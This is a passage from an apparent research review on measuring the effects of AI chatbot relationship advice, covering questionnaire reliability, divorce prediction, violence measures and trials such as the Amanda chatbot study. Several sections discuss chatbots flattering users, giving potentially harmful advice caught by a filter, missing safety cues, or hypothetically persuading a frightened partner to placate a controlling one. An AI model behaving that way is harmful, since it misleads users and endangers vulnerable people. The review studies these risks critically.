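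Reliability also varies with who answers. *How Happy Are You With Your Relationship?* (Körner and Gauglitz, 2026) reports alphas of 0.89 to 0.91 for a German CSI-4 in five samples totalling 1,526 people. In *Association of relationship satisfaction with blood pressure*, a study of older adults in rural Burkina Faso in which interviewers asked the questions, alpha was 0.84. With the same standard deviation of 4.7, an alpha of 0.84 would raise the threshold from 3.2 points to 5.2.

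The same formula can be used to compare scales. The smallest reliable change for one person, in standard deviations, is 2.77 × √(1 − reliability).

| Scale | Reliability | Smallest reliable change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| CSI-16 | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| DAS, total | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| CSI-4 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DAS, affection questions only | 0.73 | 1.44 |

These thresholds apply to one person. A trial compares averages, in which individual errors largely cancel out, so it can detect much smaller differences. With 400 people in each group, a one-point gap on the CSI-4 (d = 0.21) would be three times its standard error. The average doesn't show whether one point matters to anyone, because it is the same if everyone becomes slightly less satisfied or if a few people become much less satisfied. Researchers can distinguish these cases by also reporting how many people in each group got reliably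 worse. Up to one in 40 people whose satisfaction has not changed will be counted by chance, so the number means little without a comparison group.

### How couples argue and cope

Satisfaction scores don't measure how partners treat each other. The Communication Patterns Questionnaire, which Andrew Christensen and Megan Sullaway wrote in 1984, covers what couples do when a problem comes up, while they discuss it and afterwards. The best-known pattern it covers is demand and withdrawal, in which one partner presses with complaints and criticism while the other goes quiet, changes the subject or leaves the room. People rate how likely each pattern is in their relationship, so one person's answers describe both partners.

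In 2016 researchers revised the scoring of the 35-item Communication Patterns Questionnaire (CPQ), using four samples totalling 1,210 people. According to the University of Utah's *Scoring instructions for 2016 revised CPQ scoring*, the new subscales are substantially more reliable than the old ones and better predict change in therapy. The CPQ has no standard cut-off like the CSI's, so researchers have to decide in advance how large a shift would count as meaningful.

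A trial of AI advice would need more than the score for demand and withdrawal. During the visit, Nadia was silent and Tom stayed out of the house. Both withdrew and neither demanded anything, so the couple could score low on demand-withdrawal, the best-known pattern, while avoiding each other completely.

Withdrawal during conflict is worth measuring because it has been linked to later divorce. Florida Tech's *Divorce Factors* describes a study by Kira Birditt and colleagues that followed 373 newlyweds from 1986. Divorce was more common over the following 16 years when partners reported withdrawal or destructive behaviour, such as yelling and contempt, in their first-year conflicts. The study could not show that withdrawal caused the divorces, since people may withdraw when a marriage is already failing.

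The Dyadic Coping Inventory covers stress more broadly, including stress that starts outside the relationship. Its subject is whether partners tell each other when they are under strain and what they do in response. Körner and Gauglitz used 20 of its items, which people rated from 1 (very seldom) to 5 (very often):

- Stress communication: showing the partner that one feels burdened.
- Supportive coping: listening to the partner and offering encouragement.
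- Negative coping: not taking the partner's stress seriously.
- Delegated coping: taking over tasks when the partner has too much to do.
- Joint coping: helping each other to see a problem in a new light.

This is close to what a chatbot might teach someone to do. If Nadia had told Tom that ten days with his mother worried her, and he had offered to do the cooking, the first and fourth scores would have risen. But the subscales are short and fairly noisy. Körner and Gauglitz report a reliability of 0.66 for supportive coping in a sample of 317 people, so one person's score would have to change by 1.6 standard deviations to show a reliable change. The inventory is better suited to comparing groups than to judging whether one couple has improved.

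### Diaries

A questionnaire about the past month relies on memory, and a person who is angry when answering may remember more arguments than there were. In a daily diary, both partners answer a few questions every evening for perhaps two weeks. They might record whether they argued, whether either of them apologised, and how close they felt. The entries are dated, so a researcher can see whether an apology came before or after a conversation with a chatbot.

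Averaging over many evenings also removes noise. If a rating from one evening has a reliability of r, the average of n evenings has a reliability of:

n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If one evening's measurement has a reliability of 0.5, 14 evenings together have a reliability of 7 ÷ 7.5, or 0.93. The formula treats day-to-day changes as noise, so it suits comparing one fortnight with another but not studying what happens the day after a chat.

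Counts of events are still uncertain. Suppose a couple argue four times in one fortnight and twice in the next. If arguments happen at random, the standard error of that difference is about √(4 + 2), or 2.4, so a fall of two could easily be due to chance. Diaries are also tiresome to keep, and people may skip the worst evenings. Writing about a relationship every night could also change it, so both groups in a trial should keep the same diary. The Weekly Questionnaire, which Christensen designed for therapists, takes less effort. Each partner answers the CSI-4 and notes the week's important incidents.

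### Recorded quarrels and the prediction of divorce

Observers can see things that partners don't report. In the method that made the University of Washington psychologist John Gottman famous, a couple discuss a disagreement on camera and trained coders score what each of them says and does. According to The Vindicator's *Math formula predicts who will divorce*, for example, a shrug loses one point, rolling the eyes loses two, and a smile earns one. A husband who says that his wife's mother is a pain in the neck, but sometimes funny, loses two points and gets one back.

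Gottman also looked for repair attempts, by which he meant anything a partner says or does to stop a quarrel from escalating, such as a joke, a touch or "let me start again". An attempt works only if the other person accepts it. Repair attempts are a narrower idea than repair as a whole, but they are an attractive outcome for a trial of AI advice because coders could count how often Nadia tries and how often Tom responds, without relying on either person's memory.

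Coding videos of couples is slow and expensive, and two coders have to agree on what they saw. Couples also tend to be more polite when someone is watching, according to the Gottman Institute's *Research FAQ*, which says that most forget about the observation after about 45 minutes.

This work became famous for the claim that it could predict divorce. The University of Washington's *UW researchers can predict newlywed divorce, marital stability with 87 percent accuracy* (2000) makes this claim about newlyweds, and the Gottman Institute cites 93.6% accuracy for a 1992 study. These figures seem less impressive when compared with the base rate, the share of couples who stay together anyway. In the Institute's illustration of Gottman's newlywed results, 130 couples stayed married and 17 divorced. Someone who knew nothing about these couples and predicted that all 147 would stay married would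 be right 88% of the time.

A forecaster with 90% accuracy could still be of little use to any one couple. Suppose she predicts 18 divorces among the 147 couples, and ten of them happen. She is right about 132 couples, or 90%, but she has missed seven of the 17 divorces and wrongly predicted divorce for eight couples. A commenter on a blog post by the statistician Gelman (2009) argued that accuracy should always be reported with the share of divorces that the method caught and the share of lasting marriages that it wrongly flagged.

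The Institute replies that the odds of picking out the red balls with 90% accuracy by luck are one in ten billion billion. That calculation compares Gottman with someone drawing balls at random. It supports the claim that his factors are related to divorce, but not the claim that he can predict whether a particular couple will divorce.

There is also a dispute about whether the studies really predicted divorce. If researchers fit a formula after learning who divorced, it will partly reflect chance features of that sample and do worse on new couples. Cross-validation addresses this by testing the finished formula on couples whose data weren't used to make it. The Institute says that six of Gottman's seven studies started from a hypothesis about which factors lead to divorce, but researchers can name the factors in advance and still choose their weights after learning who divorced. The abstract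 of *A two-factor model for predicting when a couple will divorce* (2002), which covers 21 divorces among 79 couples, describes its model as "post hoc" and puts "predict" in quotation marks.

Supporters of this research accept part of the criticism. *The Premarital Communication Roots of Marital Distress and Divorce* concedes that few individual studies have passed cross-validation, but argues that enough findings recur across studies to justify some confidence. This is a reasonable defence of the finding that contempt and withdrawal are bad signs, but not of the 90% figures.

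Larger samples and newer methods have not reproduced those figures. Bocconi University's *Machine learning predict if you'll leave your partner* describes a study of 2,038 German couples followed for an average of 12 years, during which 45% split up. The researchers trained a model on half of the data and tested it on the other half. It predicted separation considerably better than conventional statistics did, but its accuracy was still limited, even with all the main predictors in the literature.

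At the other extreme, *Predicting Divorce Prospect Using Ensemble Learning* reports 100% accuracy from questionnaire answers. Such scores are easier to reach when the divorces have already happened. In the public *Divorce Predictors data set* (2019), 84 of the 170 people were already divorced when they answered questions about their marriages, so a model trained on their answers learns how divorced people describe a marriage in hindsight.

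In a trial of AI advice, a recorded quarrel is good evidence of how a couple argue but poor evidence of whether they will stay together. To measure separation, researchers have to ask the couples later whether they have separated.

### Violence and coercive control

The standard questionnaire on violence between partners is the Revised Conflict Tactics Scales. It has 78 questions in 39 pairs, with one question in each pair about what the person did and one about what the partner did. They cover negotiation, psychological aggression, physical assault, sexual coercion and injury. People say how often each act occurred in the past year, from once to more than 20 times, or that it has never happened. *The long-term collateral consequences of juvenile justice involvement for females* used a 20-item short form of the questionnaire.

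Asking about the past year causes trouble in a short trial. If a researcher asks four months after the advice was given, two-thirds of that year came before the advice. The researcher would instead have to ask both groups about the time since the trial began.

Physical violence is also uncommon in most samples, and averages represent rare events poorly. *A comprehensive assessment of personality traits and psychosocial functioning* analysed only verbal aggression for this reason. A trial of advice has more reason to measure physical violence, because it is among the worst things that advice could contribute to. But if an assault occurred in 2% of couples in one group and 3% in the other, detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 3,800 couples in each group. A smaller trial that finds no difference in violence has not shown that the advice is safe, and its researchers should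 look into each serious incident individually. The reliable change index doesn't help here, because a first assault matters even if the change in a couple's score is small in standard deviations.

Counting acts also removes their context. Someone who shoves a partner to get out of a locked room scores a point for physical assault, and so does the partner who locked the door and shoves back. The scales also largely miss coercive control, where one person dominates another by isolating them from friends, monitoring their phone, controlling their money or making threats. A controlling partner may rarely need to hit the other, so a couple could score close to zero for assault while one of them lives in fear. A trial would therefore need separate questions about fear, monitoring and freedom to see other people.

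Violence and control need their own outcome because they can make the other scores misleading. Suppose Tom frightens Nadia, and a chatbot persuades her to apologise and stop objecting to his plans, so the quarrels end. A diary would show fewer arguments, coders would see less hostility, and her repair intention would have risen. These measures would all improve even though the relationship had become more dangerous for her. Combining safety and satisfaction in a single total would also mislead, because a gain in one could cancel out a loss in the other.

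Asking about violence can put someone in danger if the violent partner can read the answers, as could happen when a trial sends its questionnaires to a shared tablet or email account. Christensen's form for couples starting therapy includes three questions on violence, and he instructs partners to complete it privately and independently.

### When separation is a good outcome

Whether a couple are still together is easy to verify but harder to interpret. *Psychological factors in the longitudinal course of battering* followed 45 violent husbands and their wives for two years, by which time 38% of the couples had separated or divorced. Among those still living together, 46% of the husbands had not reduced their severe violence. A study that counted staying together as success would have included these couples, about 13 of the remaining 28, among its successes.

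Staying together can be a poor guide to happiness in less extreme cases too. In the German study that Bocconi University describes, when the man was satisfied with his life, couples were more likely to stay together the more satisfied the woman was. When his satisfaction was low, this was true only up to a certain level of her satisfaction. Above that level, couples were more likely to separate the more satisfied she was. One possible reason is that a woman whose life is otherwise going well finds it easier to leave.

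Researchers cannot ethically order couples at random to separate, but the economist Steven Levitt found a way to get close. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) describes a website he opened in January 2013 for people who were struggling to make a decision. They chose a question, rated their happiness, and tossed a virtual coin. Heads generally meant making the change, and tails meant leaving things as they were for at least two months. Levitt surveyed them again after two and six months, and about 30% also named a friend or relative he could survey. The site collected 22,511 usable tosses, of which 1,686 were about whether to break up with a partner.

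A surprising number of people obeyed. Two months later, those who got heads on the break-up question were 17 percentage points more likely to have broken up than those who got tails, and after six months the gap was 16 points. Because the coin was random, Levitt could estimate what breaking up did to people whose decision it had changed:

effect of breaking up = (average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) ÷ (share who broke up after heads − share who broke up after tails)

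At six months the estimate was 2.7 points. With a gap of 0.157 in the share who broke up, this implies that the heads group was about 0.42 points happier on average (2.7 × 0.157). The published article describes the happiness scale as seven-point in some places and ten-point in another, but the working paper, Levitt (2016), says that people rated themselves from 1 to 10, which makes a gain of 2.7 very large.

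The estimate is also very uncertain, with a standard error of 1.26 and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 5.2. At two months the estimate was 0.6, with a standard error of 0.8, which is compatible with no benefit or with harm. Levitt reports separate six-month results for 20 questions, and only quitting a job and breaking up showed a statistically significant effect on happiness. With 20 tests, one such result would be likely by chance. However, the combined estimate for all the important decisions was 2.2 points, with a standard error of 0.65, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

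The sample and the missing replies are further reasons for caution. Most participants came through media connected with *Freakonomics*, the economics book that Levitt co-wrote, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. Many never answered the later surveys. On the important questions, people who had followed the coin, according to their friends and relatives, were five to seven percentage points more likely to reply than those who had not. Levitt concludes that the results probably exaggerate the coin's influence on behaviour, but he sees no clear sign of strong bias in the happiness estimates.

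The result applies only to people so undecided that a coin toss could decide for them. Someone in a broadly happy relationship who left because of a chatbot's reply might well be worse off. Levitt also didn't survey the partners, so the experiment could not measure any loss to the person left behind.

Even with these weaknesses, the experiment is hard to reconcile with the idea that every separation following advice is a harm. It also shows how easily undecided people can be influenced, even by a coin toss that they know offers no reasons for either choice. A chatbot that tells someone to leave also gives reasons, which may be based on only one partner's account.

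### Three ways to score a separation

Researchers have to decide before a trial begins how to count couples who separate. The simplest rule is to treat every separation as a failure. Under this rule nobody has to judge anyone's reasons, and it suits advice for couples in which both partners have said they want to stay together. It is a bad rule for a general chatbot, because a chatbot could score best by talking frightened people into staying.

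Treating separation as neutral can create a bias, even though it sounds fairer, because it often means leaving separated couples out of the analysis. A person without a partner can't answer the CSI, so advice that broke up unhappy couples would seem to make couples happier. Suppose ten people in ten different relationships answer the CSI-4, and five score 8 and five score 16, for an average of 12. If three of the low scorers break up and drop out, the average for the other seven is 13.7. The group's average has moved from below the distress cut-off to above it, although nobody's relationship has improved.

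The third rule is to follow both people whether or not they stay together and score how each of them is doing. Researchers could ask everyone about life satisfaction, loneliness, fear and safety on the same dates. This comes closest to measuring what people care about, and it can show that a separation rescued one person or that a reconciliation trapped another. It is also the most expensive approach, because researchers have to stay in touch with two people who may no longer speak to each other. Well-being also depends on work, health and money, so the effect of any advice will be harder to detect. Timing matters too, since Levitt's two-month survey alone would have missed the gain that appeared at six months, and six months may be too early to judge a divorce that involves children and a shared house.

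Following both partners can also show that their interests conflict, and no formula can settle that conflict. Suppose Nadia leaves and is two points happier a year later, while Tom is two points less happy. Their average is unchanged, so reporting only the average would hide that the advice helped one of them at the other's expense. It is better to report the two results separately, along with the number of separations, without calling that number good or bad. Safety should not be part of this trade-off, because a violent partner's unhappiness at being left is not a reason against leaving.

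Separation doesn't always end violence. Some people assault a former partner to regain control, and the risk can rise when the other person leaves. If researchers stopped asking about violence once a couple separated, they would miss these assaults and record some of the people who most needed help as safe.

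## Trials of one advice session with a later follow-up

The experiments on sycophancy ended with the conversation, so they could not record whether anyone apologised afterwards. In two randomised trials, researchers contacted participants again two to three weeks after a single session with a chatbot. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of a chatbot built for relationship problems.

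| | AI Security Institute trial | Amanda trial |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 2,302 UK adults | 258 adults in relationships, mostly in the UK |
| Subject | Health, careers or relationships | A specific problem with a partner |
| Comparison arm | A chat about hobbies | A writing exercise |
| Follow-up | Two to three weeks | Two weeks |
| Main outcomes | Following the advice; the user's own well-being | Satisfaction, communication, the problem itself, well-being |
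| Answers from the partner | None | None |

### Three in four said they followed the advice

In July 2025 the Institute's researchers recruited a sample broadly representative of UK adults. Each person chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a 20-minute conversation with one of nine versions of GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in May 2024.

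Eight versions gave personal advice, covering every combination of three settings: whether the instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for specific, actionable suggestions, and whether the model received the person's demographic details and questionnaire answers. The ninth version talked with a control group of 256 people about their hobbies or interests. About 95% of participants came back for the follow-up, with no sign that dropout differed between groups.

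Of those who had received personal advice, 75.6% said they had followed it, compared with 59.5% of the control group, whose chatbot also made suggestions. The gap was 16 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 22). The high figure in the control group raises doubts about how people answer such a question. Of the three settings, only personal information made a reliable difference, raising the share who said they had followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

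Luettgau and colleagues also broke the figures down by topic. Of the people who discussed relationships, 70.5% followed the advice, compared with 73.0% for health and 64.8% for careers. The relationship figure did not differ significantly from either of the others. All three are below the overall 75.6%, so the breakdown, which includes 1,698 people, cannot cover everyone who received advice. People who talked about something else, such as sleep or exercise, may have followed advice more often.

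People were not much more cautious when more was at stake. Even among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice. The researchers also had a language model rate how consequential, reversible and time-consuming each conversation's main suggestion was, and found no link between these ratings and whether people acted on it. People don't follow every suggestion a chatbot makes, though. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications.

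People who said straight after the chat that they meant to follow the advice were more likely to report later that they had, which is consistent with older research on intentions and behaviour. Overall sycophancy in the chatbot's replies was not clearly related to whether people followed the advice. In an exploratory analysis of its components, people were more likely to follow the advice when the replies flattered them or sought their approval. Users who seek praise may also be readier to act on advice, which could explain this association.

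For couples and families, the main gap in these results is that nobody recorded what the advice recommended. Nadia would count as having followed advice whether it led her to wait for Tom's apology or to apologise first. The instructions for rating consequences put both marriage and divorce at the highest level, which makes sense as a measure of stakes but doesn't show whether the advice brought two people together or drove them apart. The relationship category was also broad, with 16 questions that covered difficulty making friends, grief, loneliness and feeling unattractive as well as trouble with parents, partners or children.

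### No lasting change in well-being

To measure well-being, Luettgau and colleagues combined 90 questions from standard questionnaires into a single score. The questions covered mood, anxiety, sleep, physical symptoms, job-related feelings and social life. People answered them before the chat, straight after it and at the follow-up.

| Personal advice compared with a chat about hobbies | Difference in well-being | 95% interval |
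|---|---|---|
| Straight after the chat | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Two to three weeks later | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 |

If these scores have a standard deviation of about one, as such scores usually do, the early difference is less than half of what researchers conventionally call small. It also doesn't show that advice made people feel worse than no conversation would have, because twenty minutes on a favourite hobby may cheer people up, and the researchers say it did so briefly. A dip might be a good sign in some conversations, since a person who has just realised they owe someone an apology may feel worse.

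People who followed the advice about their partner had better well-being at the follow-up than people who didn't. In the control group, which got advice about gardening, the difference was if anything larger (0.17 compared with 0.11), so following advice about a partner can't explain it. More motivated people may both act on suggestions and feel better over the next few weeks.

A minority could also have been harmed even though the average was near zero, so the researchers counted how many people crossed a clinical threshold for depression or anxiety, or got reliably worse. Around 6 to 8% did so in each condition, with similar rates whether people had talked about problems or hobbies.

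This is good evidence that one such conversation does little to an adult's general well-being, but the trial did not measure satisfaction with a partner, conflict at home or separation. There are also no separate well-being results for people who discussed relationships. Nadia's well-being score could have returned to normal by the end of Tom's mother's visit while Tom was still spending every evening out of the house.

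The chatbot was also safer than the one people had at home. The researchers trained a second model to detect harmful advice, and the software replaced any reply that this model flagged before the participant could see it. Staff reviewed the flagged replies and judged that 0.09% of everything the chatbot wrote was potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such reply. These rates are low, but because the software replaced the flagged replies, the trial could not measure what happens to someone who acts on such a reply.

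### Amanda and the writing exercise

Vowels and colleagues came closer to studying rupture and repair, because everyone in their trial had a partner and had named a problem with that person. Their chatbot, Amanda, was GPT-4o instructed to act as a relationship therapist. It was told to reflect back what the person said, offer validation and empathy, ask one question at a time, and give no advice until after at least ten exchanges. Conversations averaged 27 exchanges.

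The comparison group did a writing exercise that Eli Finkel and colleagues had tested on married couples over two years. People first described only what each person did in a recent disagreement. They then wrote about how a neutral third party who wanted the best for everyone would see it, what stops them from taking that view during arguments, and how they might do so over the next two weeks. Both sessions took up to about half an hour.

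The researchers expected both groups to improve and Amanda's group to improve more. They tested 14 outcomes, and 13 of them improved over time in the two groups taken together. The exception was confidence in the relationship's future, which was high to begin with. These are some of the averages:

| Outcome | Amanda: before | After | Two weeks | Writing: before | After | Two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
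| Satisfaction (CSI-4) | 15.89 | 16.30 | 16.46 | 16.58 | 16.75 | 16.95 |
| Distress about the problem | 3.92 | 3.57 | 3.20 | 3.50 | 3.37 | 2.82 |
| Severity of the problem | 4.29 | 3.84 | 3.56 | 3.97 | 3.61 | 3.40 |
| Communication about the problem | 4.63 | 5.09 | 5.30 | 4.62 | 5.09 | 5.33 |
| Partner demands, participant withdraws | 3.11 | 2.80 | 2.75 | 3.16 | 3.24 | 3.05 |
| Own well-being | 4.08 | 4.11 | 4.30 | 4.14 | 4.15 | 4.32 |

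Only one outcome changed differently in the two groups. Right after the session, people who had talked to Amanda reported less of the pattern in which their partner presses them and they withdraw. The difference was no longer significant two weeks later. With 14 outcomes tested, one such result could easily be due to chance. The writing group reported less distress about the problem than the Amanda group, but this difference existed before the session, so the exercise cannot have caused it.

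Of the 0.57 points that Amanda's group gained in satisfaction, 0.41 came before most of them could have talked to their partner. Withdrawal also dropped early, though nobody's habits in an argument can change during half an hour at a keyboard. These early gains reflect a change in how people saw their relationship, so they belong to the belief stage of the chain even though the questions were about the couple. At the follow-up, Vowels and colleagues also asked whether people had put what they learned into practice with their partner, which would have been evidence about action, but the article does not report the answers.

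The article gives the CSI-4 a range of 0 to 23, but the questions on the form that Christensen uses add up to a maximum of 21. The 23 is probably an error in the text, because the averages and spread in the trial are close to the usual ones for the 21-point version. The stated range of 0 to 6 for the question about hopefulness must also be wrong, because an average of 5.94 with a standard deviation of 1.18 is impossible on that scale. Those figures would fit a scale from 1 to 7. Neither error affects the comparison between the groups, but converting the scores into percentages of the maximum requires the corrected ranges.

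### Would people have improved anyway?

Vowels and colleagues conclude that the two treatments were "comparably effective", meaning that both worked and that they worked about equally well. The evidence that both worked is that people improved, but people with a relationship problem often improve without help.

One reason is regression to the mean. A measurement reflects a person's usual level plus whatever is unusual about that day. People who are picked out for an extreme score will tend to score closer to average the next time, because the unusual part is unlikely to repeat itself. If the two measurements have a correlation of r, then:

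expected later score = average + r × (first score − average)

Nadia would be more likely to sign up for a trial about relationship problems the day after the dinner than during a quiet week. Suppose people like those in the Amanda trial ordinarily rate their distress about a problem at 3.0, and ratings two weeks apart correlate at 0.5. Participants' ratings averaged 3.7 at the start. Without treatment, their expected average two weeks later would be 3.0 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 3.35. That drop of 0.35 is half the drop the trial recorded, from 3.7 to 3.0.

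These values for the ordinary rating and the correlation are guesses. The argument applies to distress and severity, because the researchers recruited people who had a current problem. It applies less well to satisfaction. Participants started at about 16.2 on the CSI-4, and Christensen gives the average as 16, so they had no low score to recover from.

People can also improve without treatment for reasons other than regression to the mean. Quarrels cool, and couples sort things out by themselves. People may change their answers when asked the same questions three times, and after spending half an hour on a task meant to help, they may expect to feel better and say that they do. Both groups would share these effects, so comparing Amanda with the writing exercise can't show how large they are. That would take a third group that only filled in the questionnaires.

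A later trial had such a group. Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, randomly assigned 254 people who had been through a breakup either to one session with a chatbot or to questionnaires alone. The chatbot, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, got people to state a painful belief about the breakup and then challenged it. Average distress fell as follows among those who answered each follow-up:

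| Fall in breakup distress | Chatbot | Questionnaires only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 7 days | 9.23 | 3.68 | 5.55 |
| After about a month | 9.84 | 7.26 | 2.58 |

Without the untreated group, the chatbot would have appeared to lower scores by nearly ten points after a month. But scores fell almost three-quarters as much among people who had only filled in forms. Their breakups were 18 months in the past on average, so time alone is unlikely to explain their improvement in those weeks. Regression to the mean, repeated questioning and dropout may each account for part of the change.

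The same trial is also evidence in favour of chatbots. The difference between groups was d = 0.70 after a week, which is a large effect for one conversation, and 0.26 after a month. Both figures may be too high, since a third of participants missed the one-week follow-up and only the chatbot group saw a personal "breakup recovery score". The trial measured the user's distress, and in most cases there was no longer a relationship to repair. One participant concluded that they had been "carrying the blame for my failed relationship" when someone they trusted had failed them. That may have been true and a relief to understand, but the chatbot had heard only one side, and the participant could have felt just as relieved if it was false.

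### Why a null difference is not equivalence

The word "comparably" in "comparably effective" rests on the lack of a significant difference between Amanda and the writing exercise. Data that show no significant difference are compatible with no difference at all, but they may also be compatible with a sizeable one, and in a small trial they usually are.

The published figures allow a rough calculation for satisfaction. Over two weeks, the average CSI-4 score rose by 0.57 points in Amanda's group and 0.37 in the writing group, a difference of 0.20. The effect size that Vowels and colleagues report for the overall rise implies that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. With 122 and 118 people at the follow-up, this gives:

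standard error of the difference = 2.7 × √(1/122 + 1/118) = 0.35

95% interval = 0.20 ± 1.96 × 0.35, or about −0.5 to 0.9

To show that two treatments are equivalent, researchers choose a margin before the trial, which is the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then check that the whole interval for the difference falls within that margin. Amanda and the writing exercise would count as equivalent with a margin of one point on the CSI-4, but not with a margin of half a point.

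The average gain in the whole trial was less than half a point on a 21-point scale, so with a margin of one point, a chatbot that did nothing could pass the test against an exercise that produced the entire gain. The interval rules out a large advantage for either treatment but is too wide to show that both produced the same small benefit. Vowels and colleagues did not set a margin because they had planned to test whether Amanda was better. The data did not support that hypothesis, and they then interpreted the null result to mean the two were "comparably effective".

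The article's account of its sample size confuses the matter further. It says that 214 people would give 90% power to detect a "small" effect of η² = 0.1. Here η² (eta squared) is the share of the variation in scores that an effect accounts for. The article's own cut-offs are 0.01 for a small effect, 0.06 for a medium one and 0.14 for a large one, so 0.1 is well above medium. For a simple comparison of two groups, the conversion to d is:

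d = 2 × √(η² ÷ (1 − η²))

By this conversion, an η² of 0.1 corresponds to a d of 0.67, while a small effect, an η² of 0.01, corresponds to a d of 0.20. If the researchers did use 0.1, they planned a trial that could reliably detect only differences of two-thirds of a standard deviation or more.

The 0.1 is more likely mislabeled, because detecting an effect of that size would take far fewer than 214 people. A standard calculation for two groups and three time points gives about 214 if the 0.1 is Cohen's f, a different measure on which 0.1 does count as small, and if repeated scores have a correlation of 0.5. Even with the label corrected, the claim about satisfaction is unsupported, because with a standard error of 0.35 the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about one point, which is twice the average gain.

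The AI Security Institute's trial had about nine times as many people, and its null result comes much closer to showing equivalence. Its interval for well-being at the follow-up, −0.07 to 0.04, makes a noticeable difference unlikely. But the trial shows only that people had similar well-being whether they talked about a problem or a hobby, which would also be true if neither conversation had any lasting effect.

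That possibility also applies to Amanda. The writing exercise was entirely about seeing the disagreement from outside, while Amanda's instructions were to validate the user and stay close to what they said, and did not mention the partner's point of view. If taking the other person's perspective is what helps, as the experiments on sycophancy suggest, the writing group should have done better. The similar results may mean that any half-hour of structured reflection helps a little, or that neither session did much and both groups were already improving.

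### People missing from the results

The main results of the Amanda trial come from a per-protocol analysis, which includes only people who completed the session. The usual alternative, an intention-to-treat analysis, keeps everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they finished. Vowels and colleagues excluded 61 of the 319 people who started the main survey. Some did not meet the entry criteria or did not finish the survey, and others abandoned the chat or could not open it.

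People who quit a chatbot halfway are probably not the ones it was helping most. If 30 of the 61 people left out belonged to Amanda's group and their satisfaction fell by two points on average, including them would cut the group's gain from 0.57 points to 0.06. The real effect of leaving them out is unknown and may be much smaller, but when the gain is only half a point, leaving out many people could change it substantially. Vowels and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may overstate how well the treatments work.

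The trial excluded anyone who reported recent thoughts of self-harm, physical harm or threats from their partner, or frequent insults and screaming. It also excluded people who could not name a specific problem. Together, these criteria removed 191 of the 615 people who completed the screening survey. Sending someone in a violent relationship to an untested chatbot would have been irresponsible. Because of these exclusions, the trial does not show whether Amanda would have advised such a person to leave, to get help or to try harder.

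Even after this screening, the researchers found three transcripts in which a therapist would have needed to check on the participant's safety. Amanda did so in one, when a woman described crying a lot, but not when another participant felt "like just giving up" or when someone described severe anxiety and low self-esteem. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, but such cases may be more common with the public version of a chatbot, which has no screening survey.

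Participants rated how well they and their partners communicated and coped with stress together. Nobody asked the partners any questions, and they may not have known about the trial.

### The case for Amanda

Vowels and colleagues have a reasonable reply to some of these criticisms. Their participants were already fairly happy in their relationships, with an average score well above the cut-off for distress, so they had little room to improve. One session also gives a chatbot no chance to build a relationship with its user over time, which the researchers see as one of its possible advantages over a worksheet. The study compared Amanda with an established exercise, which is a harder test than comparing it with nothing, and Amanda did not do noticeably worse.

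Participants also rated Amanda well, giving it 4.19 out of 5 for usability and 4.75 out of 6 for working alliance, the sense that client and therapist are pursuing the same goals. Their main complaints were that its replies were repetitive and somewhat generic. Such ratings are weak evidence of benefit, but they matter for access, because many couples never see a therapist due to cost or stigma. People may also find a chatbot easier to use than a writing exercise. Nadia, for example, was more likely to open a chatbot at midnight than to write four short essays about her evening.

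Laura Vowels, who led the research, went further in the press release carried by Scimex's *Can a chatbot help couples through their disagreements?* (2025), saying that a single session "can meaningfully improve relationship satisfaction". The average gain in satisfaction was about a sixth of the smallest change that would count as reliable for one person. An average gain that small could still be worthwhile if it were real and lasted, because a session with Amanda costs so little. But the trial cannot establish that Amanda caused the gain, and the writing exercise costs even less.

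### Later trials

*Evaluating the Efficacy of Amanda* tested a voice version of Amanda on a smaller group of 54 people, who answered questions before a session, straight afterwards and two weeks later. They reported less distress about their problem and better communication at both later points, but broader measures of the relationship improved only after two weeks. Their own well-being did not change significantly, although it had risen after two weeks in the text trial. These are all changes over time, so they have the same alternative explanations as the gains in the larger trial.

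Other researchers have studied both partners by having the AI join their conversation instead of advising one of them in private. *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (Jiang, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 36 couples to one of three chatbots that led them through questions designed to bring people closer. The first only asked the questions, the second also encouraged and reassured each person, and the third did all of this and prompted the partners to support each other. The second and third both got people to disclose more, but only the third reliably increased closeness. This suggests that a chatbot can help someone open up without making the couple any closer, which a study like Amanda's would have trouble detecting. However, the study was about intimacy, and couples did not have to be in conflict to take part.

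Chan, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *SpeakSoftly*, tested software for quarrels by text message. It holds back a message that contains an insult or accusation and suggests gentler wording, which the sender can ignore. In staged 16-minute arguments about moderately sore subjects, people rated the friendliest version as more effective than having no help. The researchers then asked couples to use the software for real conflicts over four weeks. These were more heated than the staged ones, and some participants found a plainer, less wordy version easier to use when they were upset. Couples could take any quarrel they considered too private to another app. Only seven couples completed this phase, too few for a statistical test of whether the software helped.

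## Trials of repeated use and of companion chatbots

Someone who asks a chatbot about one quarrel may well ask again after the next. One reply blaming Tom might give Nadia a bad week, but three months of such replies could change what she expects from talking to him. In several recent trials, people used a chatbot for two to four weeks, but the researchers mostly measured participants' social lives in general, so the results are only indirect evidence about couples.

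### Three weeks of personal advice

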